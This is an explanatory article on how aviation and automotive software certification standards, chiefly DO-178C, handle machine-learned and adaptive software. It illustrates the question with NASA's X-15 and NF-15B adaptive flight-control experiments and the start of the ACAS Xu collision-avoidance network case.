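# How safety certification standards treat software that learns

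## What certification asks of software, and what machine learning changes

In safety certification, a public authority decides whether the design of an aircraft, a medical device or some other hazardous product is safe enough to use. Such designs have relied increasingly on software since the 1980s. Engineers wrote the standards for this software on the assumption that people would write down what a program must do, write the program line by line, and test it against those requirements. In machine learning, a computer instead derives the program's behaviour from examples, so nobody writes the rules that the finished program follows. Some learning programs can also go on changing after they enter service.

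Aircraft developers follow DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in December 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C a few weeks later. Car makers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misjudges a situation. DO-178C is the easiest of the three to check a neural network against because its requirements are a numbered list of objectives.

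### How an approval works

When a manufacturer submits a new aircraft type, the authority (the FAA in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, in Europe) first decides which regulations and special conditions apply (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). The manufacturer then proposes its means of compliance, a method, often an industry standard, that the regulator accepts as showing that the design meets a rule. For software, the usual choice is DO-178C. The guidance in EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) is "an acceptable means, but not the only means", and an applicant who prefers another must show an equivalent level of software safety and get EASA's approval for that product.

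An applicant who uses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for the software's assurance level and keep the records that prove it. Each objective specifies a result, such as source code that is traceable to low-level requirements, but not the method for achieving it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a project that used short repeated cycles instead of the traditional sequence of phases and still met the objectives for the strictest level.

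The authority certifies a complete aircraft or engine with the software inside it, not the software alone, and the certificate covers one design. For every software level that has objectives except the lowest, the source code is part of the design data on record. Before modifying previously approved software, a developer must carry out a change impact analysis to determine how far the change reaches and what verification it requires. EASA also expects maintenance crews to be able to check the part number of software they load on the aircraft, and expects safeguards against someone accidentally starting a load during cruise.

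Some industries instead use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby regards a standard as a generic safety case whose argument the drafting committee agreed on but never wrote out. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA report for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out that argument for DO-178C. The two core claims they found are that the software's requirements faithfully refine those of the surrounding system, and that the running code satisfies the software's requirements. Both claims are about correctness. They support a conclusion about safety only if the system requirements are right, which a separate process outside DO-178C is supposed to ensure.

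### From the severity of a failure to an assurance level

That separate process starts from what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed, misbehaved or acted when it should not. US and European rules sort the outcomes into five categories, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", and the worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be. For a catastrophic condition, the accepted probability is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Rushby gives one derivation, which assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these 100 conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

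The category also sets the software's assurance level, which determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Aviation calls this the design assurance level (DAL) and grades it from A to E. The objective counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. For an objective "with independence", someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Tolerated rate of that condition, per flight hour | Objectives | With independence | Structural coverage |
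|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 | Statement, decision |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | Minor | above 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No safety effect | none set | 0 | 0 | None |

Older texts give 66, 65, 57 and 28 for Levels A to D, which are the counts for the previous edition, DO-178B.

The failure rates in the table apply to an aircraft function as a whole, including its hardware, software and backups. The software is not assigned a failure rate. Instead, its designers are given a longer or shorter list of objectives. One reason is that a program does not wear out as a pump does, but fails whenever the conditions that trigger its error occur. According to Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, the statistical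 methods that work for physical devices do not carry over to software. Testing could not establish a rate of one failure in a billion hours either, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

Rushby calls this a conundrum, because it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. He favours treating software as possibly perfect, where "perfect" means it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. On his account, each added objective raises the probability that the software is perfect. The record gave this view some support, since in 2011 he could write that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software, working as specified, pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. These crashes fit another of his observations,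 that most software errors begin as mistakes in the requirements, which DO-178C assumes are correct.

The car standard, ISO 26262, uses a similar scale with the letters reversed. Assessors rate how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the driving situation arises and how easily the driver or others could still avoid harm. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A hazard with the worst rating on all three gets ASIL D, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. The standard sets numerical failure targets for hardware. For software, it lists methods in tables and recommends them more strongly as the ASIL rises.

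### One requirement, from the aircraft to the test

The objectives are easiest to understand by following a single requirement. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) built software that keeps a drone away from other aircraft and documented it for Level B. The project was a university demonstration that was not fully integrated or certified by any authority, but its documents follow the pattern of a real certification project.

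The chain starts with system requirements allocated to software. One requires the system to calculate its surveillance volume from the range of its sensor and the angles the sensor covers horizontally and vertically. The team turned this into a high-level requirement that the software detect traffic within that volume. High-level requirements describe what the software does but not how. Low-level requirements come next, and are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further questions. One has the traffic-detection function fetch the sensor inputs when the sensor is active, and another has it check that the range and angles lie within safe limits. The team drew the behaviour as a diagram in the modelling program Simulink, which generated most of the C code, and wrote the connecting code by hand. Finally, they derived test cases from the high-level and low-level requirements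 and ran 44, all of which passed.

A tool recorded the links between these stages. Traceability means having such links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it, and back. Engineers can use them to find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for. Zietsman (2026) points out in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that such code counts against an applicant even when it works correctly.

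The chain catches errors well before any code exists. When the drone team checked its high-level requirements with a formal tool, it found a case in which the software recognised a collision threat but no avoiding manoeuvre followed. Two requirements had been vague about when a manoeuvre should start and which threat took priority. The team tightened them and added two derived requirements, which arise during software design and have no direct parent in the system requirements. Developers have to pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft, because these additions could create a hazard that nobody considered earlier in the process.

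### How much of the code the tests must reach

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirement-based tests have exercised. Testers write the tests from the requirements and only then measure which parts of the code the tests failed to reach, an order that Hayhurst and colleagues discuss at some length. A tester who writes tests by reading the code will tend to accept whatever the code does as correct, and will not notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Unreached code means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

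DO-178C uses three measures of test coverage, each stricter than the last. Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage adds that every decision, such as the one in an "if" statement, has come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) adds that each condition inside a decision has changed the outcome by itself.

Suppose the software should command an avoiding manoeuvre when another aircraft is present (A) and is either closing (B) or already too near (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Four tests achieve MC/DC, where TTF means that A and B are true and C is false:

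| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | true |
| FTF | false | true | false | false |
| TFF | true | false | false | false |
| TFT | true | false | true | true |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes, which shows that A affects the decision independently. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT for C. TTF and FTF alone would satisfy decision coverage, but code that mistakenly read "A and B" would pass both of those tests and fail TFT.

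A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination of conditions takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report that five Level A avionics units from 1995 contained more than 16,000 logical expressions with a single condition and only two with 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years, but MC/DC needs about 37 tests.

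In Zrelli and colleagues' first measurement, one file reached only 62% statement coverage and 39% decision coverage, largely because the tests never called helper functions that Simulink had generated. Coverage analysis is meant to reveal untested code like this. The team expected more specialised test cases to raise the figures. Both measures are objectives at Level B, so an applicant would have to close the gap or justify it.

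Rushby argues that MC/DC has benefits its definition doesn't mention. Tests derived from requirements can reach every branch only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so developers must write detailed requirements to meet the objective. The testing also exposes dead code. A developer may propose a substitute for an objective if it serves the same intent, but most of the intents were unwritten when Rushby raised the problem. The companion document to DO-178C has since added a rationale for each objective. Even so, Holloway and Graydon found many steps where neither document explains why the listed evidence should be enough. Anyone who wants to replace an objective for learned software therefore has to guess at part of its intent.

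### What training does to the chain

A neural network is a program made of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple fixed function. Its behaviour depends on the weights, of which there may be thousands or many millions. Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x. In training, a computer runs the network on N examples with known answers y, measures the average error

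L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ),

and nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces it, w ← w − η∇L(w), many times over. Here ℓ scores the error on one example, ∇L points towards increasing error and η is the size of the step. Inference is the use of the trained network: a new x goes in, f(x; w) comes out, and w stays as it was.

The timing of training relative to approval matters a great deal. In a frozen model, the developer fixes the trained parameters before approval, and they do not change in use. In offline retraining, engineers train a new version away from operation, then verify it and release it as a controlled change. In online learning, the system changes its own parameters during operation, using data it encounters.

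Developers of learned systems also have to state an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which a system or model should work. For a camera system that detects runways, the ODD might specify daylight, paved surfaces and a range of approach angles. The ODD matters more than a list of operating limits does for ordinary software, because it determines which examples belong in the training and test data.

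If a neural network performs the drone's task of detecting traffic within its surveillance volume, the system and high-level requirements still apply, but the chain of requirements stops there. Nobody can write a low-level requirement that weight number 4,217 should equal 0.31, because that weight affects almost every output and means nothing alone. Training from different random values may set it to −0.2 in a network that performs just as well. The requirement constrains all the weights together, through the training examples, so no single weight can be traced back to a requirement of its own. DO-178C does cover numbers that affect a program's behavior from outside its code, which it calls parameter data items, and one of its objectives is that such a file be correct and complete. But a reviewer can only judge a value correct by comparing it with a requirement for that value.

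Code coverage fails in another way. The code that runs a neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, much the same whether the network detects runways or recognizes handwriting. A few inputs will exercise all of it, whatever the weights are, so 100% coverage is no evidence about what the network learned.

Two studies examined whether machine learning can meet the objectives at the lower levels. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) finds that a developer can meet the Level D objectives despite "major incompatibilities" between conventional software development and machine learning. The objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage apply at Level C but not at Level D. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a Level C study of a network that recognises runway signs, uses the trained network itself as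 the low-level requirements and leaves structural coverage of the network's code out of scope as unrepresentative. Treating the network as its own detailed specification satisfies the wording of an objective, but it removes the independent description that testers were supposed to check the code against. The objectives are harder to meet for a network that replaces a collision-avoidance table. To substitute for the missing links, EASA proposes learning assurance, which is planned evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

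### Three meanings of "deterministic"

None of the 71 objectives in DO-178C requires determinism by name, although engineers often say neural networks are hard to certify because certified software must be deterministic and neural networks are not. "Determinism" covers at least three separate properties, and a learning system can have some of them without the others.

Repeatability means that the same input always gives the same output. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines it this way in its glossary of machine-learning certification, and adds that a frozen model on suitable hardware may qualify. A frozen model should be repeatable because its arithmetic is fixed, though a parallel processor that adds numbers in a varying order can change the last digits. Zietsman objects that even a fixed model can vary when it picks its outputs by random sampling. Chatbots usually run this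 way, but sampling is a design choice, and a network that reports the position of a runway doesn't need it. Zietsman also presents the loss of traceability as a consequence of non-determinism, but the two problems are separate, because a frozen network can be perfectly repeatable and still have weights that can't be traced to anything.

Bounded execution time means that the answer arrives before a known deadline even in the worst case. Under DO-178C, reviewers check this as part of confirming that the source code is accurate and consistent. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, lists worst-case timing among the points that the 2011 edition clarified. Many neural networks have more predictable timing than ordinary programs, because a plain layered network performs the same number of operations for every input, whereas a program full of branches and loops may take a rare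 slow path that no tester has timed.

The remaining property is a fixed configuration, meaning that the software in service behaves like the version people tested. DO-178C secures this through configuration management, which Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction includes even at Level D. Both frozen models and models retrained offline keep this property, but retraining can make change impact analysis less useful. The analysis normally saves work by confining a change to a few modules, whereas a round of training can change every weight and so affect the whole network.

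Online learning breaks it. After each new observation the system makes an update such as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇ℓ(f(xₜ; wₜ), yₜ),

and the network in operation at time t is f(x; wₜ), while the one that the authority approved was f(x; w₀). Such a system can still be repeatable in the strict sense, since the same starting weights and the same history lead to the same result. The update is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so its timing can have a bound as well. But after a few thousand updates the aircraft carries weights that nobody has tested, under a part number that has not changed, and two aircraft that left the factory identical may respond differently to the same gust.

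SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) assessed whether existing aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning and set out what a new one would need. SAE and EUROCAE have since been drafting that standard together as ARP6983/ED-324, with a target date of December 2026, according to Zietsman. They have started with the easier case. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only frozen models that learned from labelled examples.

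## A flight controller that learned in the air: NASA's F-15 experiments

Since the 1950s, engineers have been building flight controllers that adjust themselves in the air. A tailplane has far more effect in dense, fast-moving air than in thin air, so settings that suit one part of a flight can make the aircraft sluggish or unstable in another. Damage and mistakes also change how an aircraft responds. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes an aircraft that went out of control in 1984 when its wing sweep changed without a matching transfer of fuel, which left it less stable than its controller could cope with.

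NASA flew self-adjusting controllers on the X-15 rocket plane in the 1960s and on a modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. Neither needed a civil certificate, but the flight records show what an authority would have to verify before granting one.

### The X-15 and the MH-96

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and dropped it. The rocket plane could then reach Mach 6 and climb above 350,000 feet, where its tail had almost no air to push against. The third X-15 carried a Honeywell controller called the MH-96. From the pilot's stick movement, it worked out the rotation rate that an ideal aircraft would reach, using a simple formula called a reference model. It then moved the tail in proportion to the error:

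tail movement = K × (rate from the model − measured rate).

K is the gain. A high gain makes the aircraft follow the model closely, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. If the tail becomes ten times as effective, the gain has to fall to about a tenth to give the same response. To find the right gain, the MH-96 raised K until a small oscillation began at the edge of instability, then adjusted K to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

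NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) covers 65 flights with the system. In a simulator, the system kept the aircraft flyable even with aerodynamic properties that made the aircraft impossible to control without it. In flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system on the other two X-15s, except in thin air, where it damped out oscillations earlier during re-entry.

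The method depended on detecting one small oscillation, and other signals could hide it or be mistaken for it. Electrical noise and sharp stick movements drove the gain too low, while slack in the control linkages let it drift too high. The most dangerous problem arose because the actuators could turn the tail surfaces at only about 26 degrees per second. A large command saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain kept rising. The tail then swung back and forth at its maximum speed. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a pitch oscillation could leave no available movement for roll. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost roll control.

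On 15 November 1967, while Major Michael Adams was climbing in the third X-15, an electrical disturbance degraded its controls. The aircraft's heading drifted, and it began to spin at about 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Adams recovered from the spin into an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7. As the air thickened, the aircraft began to oscillate. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* attributes this oscillation to the adaptive controller, the MH-96. The aircraft broke up under the load, and Adams died. The joint NASA and Air Force accident board blamed the original loss of control on a combination of distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, with the electrical fault adding to the pilot's workload. The MH-96 therefore did not cause the spin by itself, but it kept Adams from completing his recovery.

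The X-15's adaptive flight controller had met every requirement of its performance specification by the end of its acceptance flights. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash of that flight as the only aerospace accident fatal to the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Research on adaptive control declined after the crash, according to a history cited in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, an account of the F-15 work by Burken, Hanson and colleagues.

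### How the F-15 controller worked

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on an NF-15B, a heavily modified early F-15 with two extra control surfaces, called canards, ahead of the wing. The system was designed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without first diagnosing the damage. The version that flew in early 2006 had three main parts.

The first part was again a reference model. In roll, it was

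τ·ṗ + p = K·δ,

where δ is the sideways stick position, p is the desired roll rate, ṗ is its rate of change, and K and τ set how far and how quickly the aircraft should respond. If the pilot holds the stick over, p rises smoothly towards Kδ and covers about 63% of the distance in τ seconds.

The baseline controller then worked out which surface movements would produce the desired motion. It used a simplified description of the aircraft, ẋ = Ax + Bu, in which x is the aircraft's motion, u is the surface positions, A describes how the motion changes by itself and B describes the effect of the surfaces. Solving for u gives

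u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax),

where ẋ_c is the commanded acceleration. Because the description is only approximate, a conventional feedback loop added a correction for the remaining error, the error accumulated over time and its rate of change. If a surface jams, B is wrong. If the airframe becomes less stable, A is wrong.

The neural network supplied a further correction, U = WᵀBₐ, which is a weighted sum of signals such as the commanded accelerations and the angle of attack. It was tiny by modern standards, with seven weights for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. It could adapt without estimating what had failed, which is why *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems* calls the method "direct adaptive". Eighty times a second, the controller updated the weights according to

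Ẇ = −G(Z·Bₐ + L|Z|W).

- Ẇ is the rate at which the weights W change.
- Bₐ is the list of input signals at that moment.
- Z is the learning signal, calculated from the tracking error, its integral and its rate of change. If all three are zero, the weights stay put.
- Z·Bₐ makes the largest changes to weights whose inputs were large while the error was large. For a weighted sum, the gradient step used in ordinary training has the same form.
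- G sets the speed of learning.
- L|Z|W pulls each weight back towards zero, and pulls harder on larger weights.

The last term limits how large the weights can grow. If an input never exceeds a size b, then once its weight is larger than b/L, the pull towards zero outweighs anything the learning term can add, and the weight shrinks.

To restrain the learning further, engineers capped the size of the weights and added dead zones, ranges of error too small to trigger learning. They flew a healthy simulated aircraft through fairly aggressive manoeuvres and set the dead-zone thresholds at 120% of the errors they saw.

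### Flying with a jammed tail surface

On the F-15, the two halves of the horizontal tail, called stabilators, provide most of the pitch and roll control. In the first set of tests, the flight computer simulated a failure by locking the left stabilator at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports that pulling or pushing the stick caused more roll than pitch.

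Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Both gave a 2 for fine tracking in the healthy aircraft. Their ratings with the jammed stabilator were:

| Jammed position | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
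| Normal | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's first flight with the failure was hard work, and the pilot called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch". By the later flight, both pilots had learned to move the stick diagonally, apparently without noticing, and this cancelled much of the unwanted roll. The network therefore had less to improve, but it still made the pitch response faster for pilot A and reduced the unwanted roll by about 30% in the −2 degree case.

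It made the handling worse for pilot B. Both ratings of 7 came with pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and amplify the motion they are meant to stop. The three jammed positions should have felt almost the same in these manoeuvres, so the difference probably came from the weights. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and traced the odd roll response mainly to one weight that fed roll commands into pitch. Setting it to zero made the roll response more normal but brought back some of the coupling between roll and pitch. Strengthening a different weight in the roll network fixed the response with no apparent drawback. The system never made that change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

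The choice of inputs was a deeper fault, according to Burken and colleagues. One input was the output of the feedback loop, which is calculated from the same error as Z. If an input is roughly c·Z, with c positive, the learning term for its weight becomes −G·c·Z², which has the same sign whether the error is positive or negative, so the weight tends to grow in one direction. The network's signals also reached the flight computer 50 to 60 milliseconds late, so there was always some error to learn from. As the weight grew, the effective gain rose too high, as it could in the MH-96, and the aircraft oscillated, which created more error.

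The redesigned version dropped that input and used one dead zone for each axis, set at 2 degrees per second in roll. It also learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres and shrank every weight slightly at each step. With the stabilator jammed at its normal position, the average rating for fine tracking was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the revised one. In turns from one bank angle to another, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 to 7 degrees per second. Burken and colleagues warn that there are too few ratings to be definitive. Engineers achieved the improvement by rewriting the learning rule between flights, which is an ordinary controlled change.

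### Flying with altered canards

The second simulated failure made the aircraft less stable in pitch. The canards normally move according to a schedule based on angle of attack, and the engineers multiplied that response by a negative number so that the canards moved the wrong way. Bosworth measured the resulting stability margins. The gain margin here is how far the strength of the control loop can fall before the aircraft becomes unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag the loop can tolerate.

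| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17° | 46° |

The programme's clearest success came at −1.5, where adaptation raised the fall in loop strength that would have destabilised the aircraft from 18% to about 44%.

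These margins, however, assume fixed weights. To calculate them, Bosworth held the weights at their average values over the test manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. In flight, the weights kept changing as the pilot repeated a manoeuvre at −1.5, and one reached its limit. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but the rising gain reduced a different margin, the one against too much gain. Bosworth warned that the trend could eventually excite vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule had no measurement of stability margin, so it would keep improving accuracy and reducing the margin until oscillations appeared.

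### Limits and switch-offs

The network ran on a single research processor with no duplicate. The worst fault engineers planned for was a hardover, in which the network suddenly commands a control surface to its limit and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes the protection they built into the main flight computers, which also ran the conventional control laws.

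The first safeguard was a set of fixed limits, including Mach 0.55 to 0.95, 15,000 to 35,000 feet and an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees. If the aircraft exceeded any of these limits, the computers switched the network off and returned to the conventional control laws. In simulation, they switched it off too late after a pitch-up hardover, at 6 g, and the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, they never switched it off because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

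The engineers therefore added a floating limiter. It let the network move the surfaces at full speed inside a narrow window, but the window could drift only slowly. If a command reached the edge, the limiter slowed it and stopped the learning. If it stayed there for 0.1 seconds in pitch or 0.25 seconds in roll, the aircraft went back to the conventional laws. In the pitch test, this cut the peak from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g. To check the loads on the airframe, the team simulated each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of its design limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it.

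The limiter did not depend on the network being correct, and putting a verified monitor around an unverified controller has since become a certification strategy. But the engineers had tuned the limiter's window separately for each type and size of simulated failure, which they could do because they had chosen the failures themselves. On an airliner with real damage, the failure would not be known in advance, so a civil version would need either one setting that suited every failure or a reliable way to identify the failure first.

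### What a stability proof guarantees

Burken and colleagues also report a Lyapunov proof that the F-15's learning rule keeps the tracking error and the weights bounded. In such a proof, the engineer defines an energy-like quantity V that is large when the aircraft is tracking badly or the weights are far from ideal, and then shows that V must fall whenever it gets too large.

A simplified version for one axis shows what the proof needs. Let e be the desired rate minus the measured rate, and use e as the learning signal Z. Let W* be the ideal weights, which would cancel as much of the failure's effect as possible, and let ε be the part that no weights can cancel. If W̃ = W − W* and the controller subtracts the network's output from its command, then

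ė = −Ke + W̃ᵀBₐ − ε.

Choose V = ½e² + ½W̃ᵀG⁻¹W̃. Inserting the update law into the rate of change of V makes the two terms containing Bₐ cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −Ke² − eε − L|e|W̃ᵀW.

In the worst case, V still falls whenever |e| is larger than (|ε| + L|W*|²/4)/K. A larger L bounds the weights more tightly but weakens the guarantee on the error.

The derivation assumes that W* exists and stays constant, so the failure must not keep changing. It also assumes that the control surfaces respond instantly and never reach their limits. On the F-15, the network's signals arrived late, and a jammed stabilator pushed the remaining surfaces closer to their limits. On the X-15, the actuators' speed limit turned an oscillation into a loss of control. Calculating the bound also requires ε and W*, which depend on the damage. Even a valid bound is weak evidence of good handling, since the first F-15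 network had a proof of this kind and still led a pilot into oscillation.

Later work tried to make the assumptions explicit. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the 1967 accident with a detailed model of the MH-96, then designed a replacement with a proof of stability. Tiwari (2010), in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, used a computer algebra tool to look for constants that would make a guarantee hold in every state that its stated assumptions allow, so a reviewer can judge each assumption separately.

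Run-time confidence measures instead check the network while it operates. The revised F-15 controller measured confidence by combining the network's output with the learning signal, and slowed learning when confidence was low. A large correction alongside a large remaining error suggests that the network is not helping. Such a measure can limit the damage from bad learning, but it gives no evidence before take-off that the learning will be good. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues held in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that learning controllers must be proved highly safe and reliable before they take on safety-critical work.

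### Adaptive software under DO-178

Honeywell examined how to certify adaptive systems, first for NASA and then for the FAA. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013) reviewed the relevant objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C and found that the main difficulty was requirements-based testing, which assumes that the software does not adapt. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) gives the underlying principle that people must be able to specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates.

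Many of the objectives are no harder than usual to meet for a controller like the F-15's. Its update law is a few lines of arithmetic that a programmer can write from a low-level requirement and trace back to it. Structural coverage is also easier to interpret than for a large trained network, because the code contains the whole learning rule, including its dead zones and limits.

Some certification objectives require the running program to comply with its requirements, but a test passed with the weights at zero is weak evidence of how the program will respond to the same input ten minutes later, after the weights have changed. Another objective requires parameter data to be correct and complete, but reviewers can check only the weights loaded on the ground, not the values that replace them in flight.

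The 2013 report argues that the task is mainly to write correct and complete high-level requirements and system-level constraints that keep the adaptation safe. Engineers would then use mathematical models and formal methods to check the requirements and supplement testing. The FAA study found it extremely difficult to say how DO-178C applies to adaptive systems in general, but possible for a particular one. It worked through every objective for an example controller and identified extra objectives for the surrounding system. *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) favored replacing the checklist with an explicit safety argument, on the grounds that standards built on past experience suit conservative fields better than fast-moving ones.

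### Adaptation or missing requirements

The flights mostly support the Honeywell diagnosis. The MH-96 met its specification, but the specification did not prevent the gain from climbing when the actuators saturated. The F-15's learning rule reduced tracking error as designed, but it also reduced the stability margin, which was not part of its objective. Bosworth proposed adding a measurement of stability margin to the learning rule or letting the reference model become less demanding after a failure, either of which would in effect add a missing requirement.

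Even with better requirements, adaptation itself would make compliance hard to prove. Suppose a rule required a gain margin of at least 6 dB at all times. The limits on the 23 weights define a box that contains every controller the aircraft could end up with. The box has 2²³ corners, or about 8.4 million, and checking them all would not be enough, because the worst case may lie inside the box. Even if every fixed setting in the box were stable, moving between settings can make a system unstable. A proof has to cover the changes as well as the settings, which again requires the Lyapunov assumptions.

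Certified aircraft already use a form of bounded adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate gains on the ground for many combinations of speed, altitude and other conditions and store them in a table, and the controller looks up or interpolates the right values in flight. The controller's response changes a great deal during a flight even though the table stays fixed. Each gain is based on a requirement, and a tester can reproduce any case because the result depends on current conditions and not on the aircraft's history. However, a schedule handles only conditions that its designers anticipated and the aircraft's sensors can measure. The X-15's designers wanted the MH-96 partly to avoid relying on air-data measurements, and the F-15 team wanted a controller that could handle damage its designers had not anticipated.

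Adaptation becomes easier to approve as its range narrows and its behaviour depends less on history. With 23 capped weights and a limiter, the F-15 network is much easier to approve on these grounds than a large network retraining itself in service would be. But the evidence for it came from a few pilots and a handful of failures, and the dead zones that suited an undamaged aircraft proved wrong for a damaged one.

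No learning flight controller appears to have won civil approval by late 2026. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) reported that gain scheduling was in use but no controller with a true learning algorithm had reached commercial service, and attributed this to the certification process. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues still found no adaptive systems in civil aviation, although industrial plants and missile guidance used them. Rules drafted since offer no easier route, as EASA proposed in 2025 to bar learning in service.

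## A neural network in place of a collision-avoidance table: ACAS Xu

The neural networks that researchers have built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, have about 600,000 weights. These are frozen, unlike the 23 weights in the F-15's controller, which changed in flight. Freezing the weights keeps the configuration fixed, but someone still has to show that they produce the correct outputs. This is easier than usual for ACAS Xu, because engineers had calculated the correct output for millions of inputs before anyone trained a network.

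### The table and its replacement

ACAS Xu is the drone version in a family of systems meant to succeed TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry. It takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. About once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right.

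Engineers worked out ACAS Xu's advice in advance. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next situations with known probabilities, and a computer scored every advisory in every situation. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). They shrank it by a factor of 180, mostly by dropping points where the scores changed smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, or about 2.4 GB at four bytes a score. An ordinary computer holds that easily, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and older avionics would need something smaller than about 120 MB.

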